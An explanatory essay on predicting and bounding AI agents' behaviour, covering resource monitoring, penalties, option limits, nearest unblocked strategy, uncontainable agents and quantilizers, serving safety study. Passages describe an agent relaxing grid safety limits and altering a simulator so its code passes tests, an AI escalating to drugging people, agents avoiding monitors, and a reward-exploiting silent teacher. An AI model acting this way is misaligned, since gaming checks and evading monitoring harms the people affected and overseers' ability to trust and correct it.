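A useful prediction has to be specific enough to guide a decision and early enough to act on. It also has to hold for all the options the agent has, including any the observer doesn't know about. It can still be uncertain. If a safeguard costs $10,000 and would prevent a $1 million accident, it is worth installing whenever the chance of the accident is above 1%. A forecast of "between 5% and 60%" is precise enough for that decision because the whole range is above 1%, but "between 0% and 100%" isn't.

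### Failures, outcomes and resources

Predictions about the failures an agent will avoid hold up best when the agent finds new options. If the warehouse robot discovers a faster way to deliver parcels, it has more to lose by driving off the loading dock, so the forecast that it will stay on the dock becomes stronger. The forecast would fail only if the discovery made a fall less of a setback, for example if the robot learned to repair itself. The observer can also make the forecast before the robot starts work, and it is specific enough to guide spending. If a fall costs the owner $20,000, the 2% limit puts the expected loss at no more than $400 a job, and the owner can decide whether a fence is worth the money. These predictions are reliable for accidents that hurt the agent as well as people, but not for harms that barely affect the agent, such as the blocked fire exit. Most writers on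 AI risk worry mainly about the second kind of harm.

Predictions about final outcomes can also come early, but they are rarely specific. Someone who expects to lose to Stockfish can decide not to bet on the game, but her prediction doesn't help her choose a move. Similarly, good grounds for expecting a superintelligence to kill everyone would be reason enough not to build it, even if nobody could describe how it would do so. But the same prediction wouldn't help anyone choose between two ways of supervising it. Outcome predictions can therefore support a decision about whether to start, provided that the observer knows the agent's goal well, but they give little guidance on what to do afterwards.

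Predictions about resources give early warning because an agent has to acquire a resource before using it. They also give a supervisor something specific to watch, such as a bank account or a set of processors. But they can be wrong, because the agent may have a substitute for the resource or may not want it enough to take it. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took forbidden shortcuts in only 18% of the runs where nothing else would finish the task. So these predictions are a good guide to what to monitor, but an agent that hasn't taken a resource may still be dangerous.

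### Watching what many plans need

A camera on any one of the van driver's three routes might record none of her trips, but a camera at the depot records at least 83% of them when ε = 0.5. For an AI system, the equivalent of the depot might be computing power, since any plan that involves a lot of calculation needs processors.

Watching such a resource also flags harmless plans, because they need it too. Suppose one AI system in 1,000 has a harmful plan. If every harmful system and 10% of the harmless ones ask for more computing power, only about 1% of the requests come from harmful systems. So a request is a reason to check what the system is doing, but not to shut it down.

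The agent may also react to the camera. If the driver dislikes being recorded as much as losing 2 points, she loses only 1 point by taking the bypass, and the guaranteed share of trips through the depot falls from 83% to 50%. If she dislikes it more than losing 3 points, the bypass becomes her best route. The camera then records fewer trips but also keeps her away from the depot, which may be what its owner wanted.

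### Making a harmful feature unprofitable

Designers can also change what an agent gains from a harmful feature. Suppose the robot gains 5 points by parking across the fire exit, and its tolerance is 1. A penalty of 6 points makes parking there a mistake, but only by 1 point, so a near-optimal robot may still do it once on every job. To limit the expected number of times to 0.01 a job, the penalty F has to satisfy

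1/(F − 5) ≤ 0.01

which means that F must be at least 105. If the robot expects to escape detection half the time, F must be 210. A designer could instead provide a parking bay that saves just as much driving. This removes the robot's reason to block the exit, though a tie wouldn't settle where it parks, so the designer would still want a penalty.

Such a penalty works only on harms that somebody has already thought of. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a way to discourage unfamiliar schemes in general. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive a very large negative reward. Suppose familiar behaviour reliably earns 0.9, and a new scheme would probably earn 1. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the scheme earns −100 instead, its expected reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so it prefers the familiar behaviour.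 Whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the agent's own policy will never trigger an event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it first. An observer could use this to predict that the agent will avoid a failure, without having to list the ways the failure might happen. But the proof applies to an idealised reasoner, and harms that take a long description may not be covered.

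### Limiting the options

Some safety predictions require no knowledge of good policies. In a forum debate about the power-seeking theorems, a critic argued that studying optimal policies was a mistake because the optimal policy in a world like ours would be impossibly complex. The critic gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy video game StarCraft II. The critic knew almost nothing about the best way to play StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar wasn't going to take over the world.

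The prediction that AlphaStar won't conquer the world is good by all three standards. AlphaStar can only send commands to a game, and no sequence of them leads to world conquest, however well it plays, so the observer doesn't need a tolerance. A defender of the theorems replied that optimality can rule things out too, since Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. But that prediction depends on Kasparov's skill, unlike the one about AlphaStar. Nobody could make the same prediction from possible outputs alone about a system that writes software and uses the internet.

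An observer can examine every option if there are few enough. Two players can fill a tic-tac-toe board in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategies can always get a draw, even against a perfect player. But Yudkowsky points out that this holds only while the opponent is confined to the board. A program that could turn its circuits into a radio might reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the other player. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began inside an evaluation, so an agent may have more options than its tester intends to give it.

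Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends giving an AI a list of approved strategies rather than a list of forbidden ones. A system with 20 approved actions and three steps has 8,000 possible plans, and a computer can easily check each one. With ten steps it has about 10¹³, so the designers would need to group the plans or find an argument that covers them all.

### When a ban moves the problem

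An observer may know that an agent will succeed without knowing how, so it is risky to block only the method the observer expects. The van driver loses only 0.1 points if her best route is closed, because she can still reach the depot by the next one, but she loses 3 if the depot itself is closed. The loss from a ban measures how much worse the agent's best substitute is. When the loss is small, the observer should expect the agent to use the substitute and check whether it does the same harm.

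Arbital calls the substitute the *nearest unblocked strategy*, and illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine, an unlisted new drug, paying people to administer heroin, and an advertising campaign for voluntary use. The programmers penalise each plan they discover. By the time the AI thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it has become too capable for anyone to change its goal.

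The same thing sometimes happens when a law forbids a profitable practice and companies adopt a very similar one that is still legal. Arbital says it happens only when the agent is searching for ways to achieve its goal, there are too many similar options for people to check, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because its designers can define checkmate exactly. A very weak chess program could still have a related problem. If it kept throwing away its queen on the right edge of the board, forbidding that might lead it to throw the queen away on the left.

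Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied in the comments that building an AI to maximise something and then adding a penalty for each bad solution "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable designers to avoid such systems, so he didn't think the problem would necessarily arise in practice. He is right about the worst designs, but a designer who never writes a list of penalties may still correct faults one at a time during training, and could run into a similar problem.

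In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can usually correct a particular failure once they have found it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits to avoid these shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid has fewer outages, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

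A safe objective must provably contain a minimum amount of information about the designers' real preferences. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1/p, where p is the average chance that an agent could reach the easiest outcome to reach if it aimed for it. If p is small, the designers need to specify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. Suppose safety means scoring 0.5 on the designers' real preferences, an agent with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which isn't much data.

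Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger, because each outcome in their example is a whole history of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify. But their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, and people can usually learn much more from an example. They also consider groups of outcomes with equal value, but still assume that learning the value of one group reveals nothing about the others. The theorem shows how correcting faults one at a time could fail, but whether it would fail for a real system depends on how well the system applies each correction to similar cases.

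### A tunnel missing from the map

A forecast also fails if the agent has an option missing from the observer's map, as with the second bypass near the depot. Suppose the van driver instead knows a tunnel that avoids the depot and is worth 10.2 to her. At ε = 0.5, any policy worth at least 9.7 is near-optimal, so she can take the tunnel every day or go through the depot every day. The true range for how often she goes through the depot is 0 to 1, not the 0.833 to 1 that the observer calculates from the map.

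| Tolerance | Probability of a visit, from the map | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.983 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.967 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A smaller tolerance makes the observer more confident but also more wrong. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two ranges don't overlap. More capable agents may therefore not be easier to predict, even if they come closer to the best value, because they may also know about more tunnels.

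The observer can allow for a missing route by estimating the chance, u, that one exists. Her guarantee then falls to (1 − u) × 0.833, or 0.67 if u is 20%. She can also check the driver's results. If the driver averages 10.2 and the map allows at most 10, the map must be wrong, but she only finds this out after the driver has used the tunnel.

Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in some area when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Such an agent could be worse than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to consider. The van driver's choice of route is unpredictable even to an observer who knows every road, so an agent can be unpredictable without being uncontainable, although Yampolskiy treats the two terms as synonyms.

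In the strong form of the problem, people wouldn't recognise the strategy as good even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. An observer who finds the tunnel on a new map can correct her forecast at once, but someone looking at the sketch can't, because they don't know the physics that makes the machine work.

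Arbital adds that people who don't know all the rules can't easily put a low upper limit on how well an agent might do. This affects every calculation of a near-optimal set, because each starts from the best achievable value. A forecast is safer when it depends on something that the unseen options would also need. Forecasters then don't have to list every option, but the forecast can fail if some option avoids that requirement.

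### Choosing among typical actions

A designer can instead build an agent that rarely takes unusual actions, even when they score well. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a design, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as those a human employee might take, weighted by how likely the employee is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

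Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the result, which also covers an action that falls across the cutoff:

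Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times as large. Suppose the employee would cause a disaster with probability one in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. It reaches this limit if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximiser, by contrast, always causes a disaster if the highest-scoring action is disastrous.

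An observer can use this bound without knowing what the disaster is or which policies are near-optimal. The bound also covers options the observer has missed. If the employee would never use the hidden tunnel, D is zero for the tunnel, so the quantilizer never uses it either.

A designer can get almost the same result by drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best, as *Explained simply quantilizers* notes. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so the probability of choosing it is at most N times D(a). With 100 draws, the probability of the disaster is again at most one in 10,000.

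### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to a single choice. Over 1,000 independent uses, a risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 0.1% for the employee. The risk grows much faster if a disaster requires several specific steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately. Two steps can multiply the employee's risk by up to 100 × 100, to 1%, and with three steps the bound no longer rules anything out. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans avoids this faster growth. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming costs are independent, and gives an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time for problems with finitely many states.

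The agent's usefulness is also limited. Suppose only one in a billion of the employee's plans would cure a disease. For the agent to choose such a plan reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion. The bound on the probability of disaster would then be 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey concludes that the method is most useful when some fairly common actions do much better than average. Otherwise, he expects plain imitation to be better in most cases.

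MIRI considers the objection that an agent content with a good result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such actions are very rare in the base distribution. But if one in 1,000 of the employee's actions would start such a project, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might start one up to 10% of the time.

The bound can also fail if actions have large hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose half of the employee's usual actions do 1,000 points of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 points of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the stated goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Carey proves that quantilizers give the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit, but no guarantee when hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited.

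He also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. Quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the stated reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in one, a hopping robot with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The pinball game was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so these experiments are better evidence against maximising a faulty reward than for quantilizing.

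Quantilization also doesn't always remove the tendency that the power-seeking theorems describe. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Suppose an agent can end in any of 1,000 equally likely states, one of which is shutdown, and q = 0.1. Shutdown is among the top 100 states in only 10% of orderings, so the agent never shuts down in the other 90%. A base distribution taken from cautious people would give shutdown more weight, but the safety would then come from those people's behaviour.

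### Learning what people would do

In practice, designers have to estimate the base distribution from examples, and small errors can matter a lot. If a person would never take some action but the learned model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it 1% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied a related method that developers use on language models in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). The method trains a model for reward but penalises *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its behaviour departs from a base model's. With a divergence of 10, the model can always do something that the base model does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

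The researchers argue that a careful imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviour in a new situation, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way, and that an agent can exploit this. They trained an AI "teacher" to get cheerful replies from a simulated student, with a total divergence of at most 10 or 20 for each conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's silence counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another model compared transcripts and preferred the base model to this teacher 89% of the time.

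Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent like this. The agent stayed close to the imitator, but probably not to the people it was trained to imitate. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the researchers say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure their theory describes. Still, an observer who relies on a bound based on typical behaviour should check whose behaviour it is and how well anyone has measured it.

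One proposal is a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The cautious imitator uses 50%, 20% and 0%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so the bound holds for the person as well as for the imitator. Requests for help become rare in the long run, but nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a large model.
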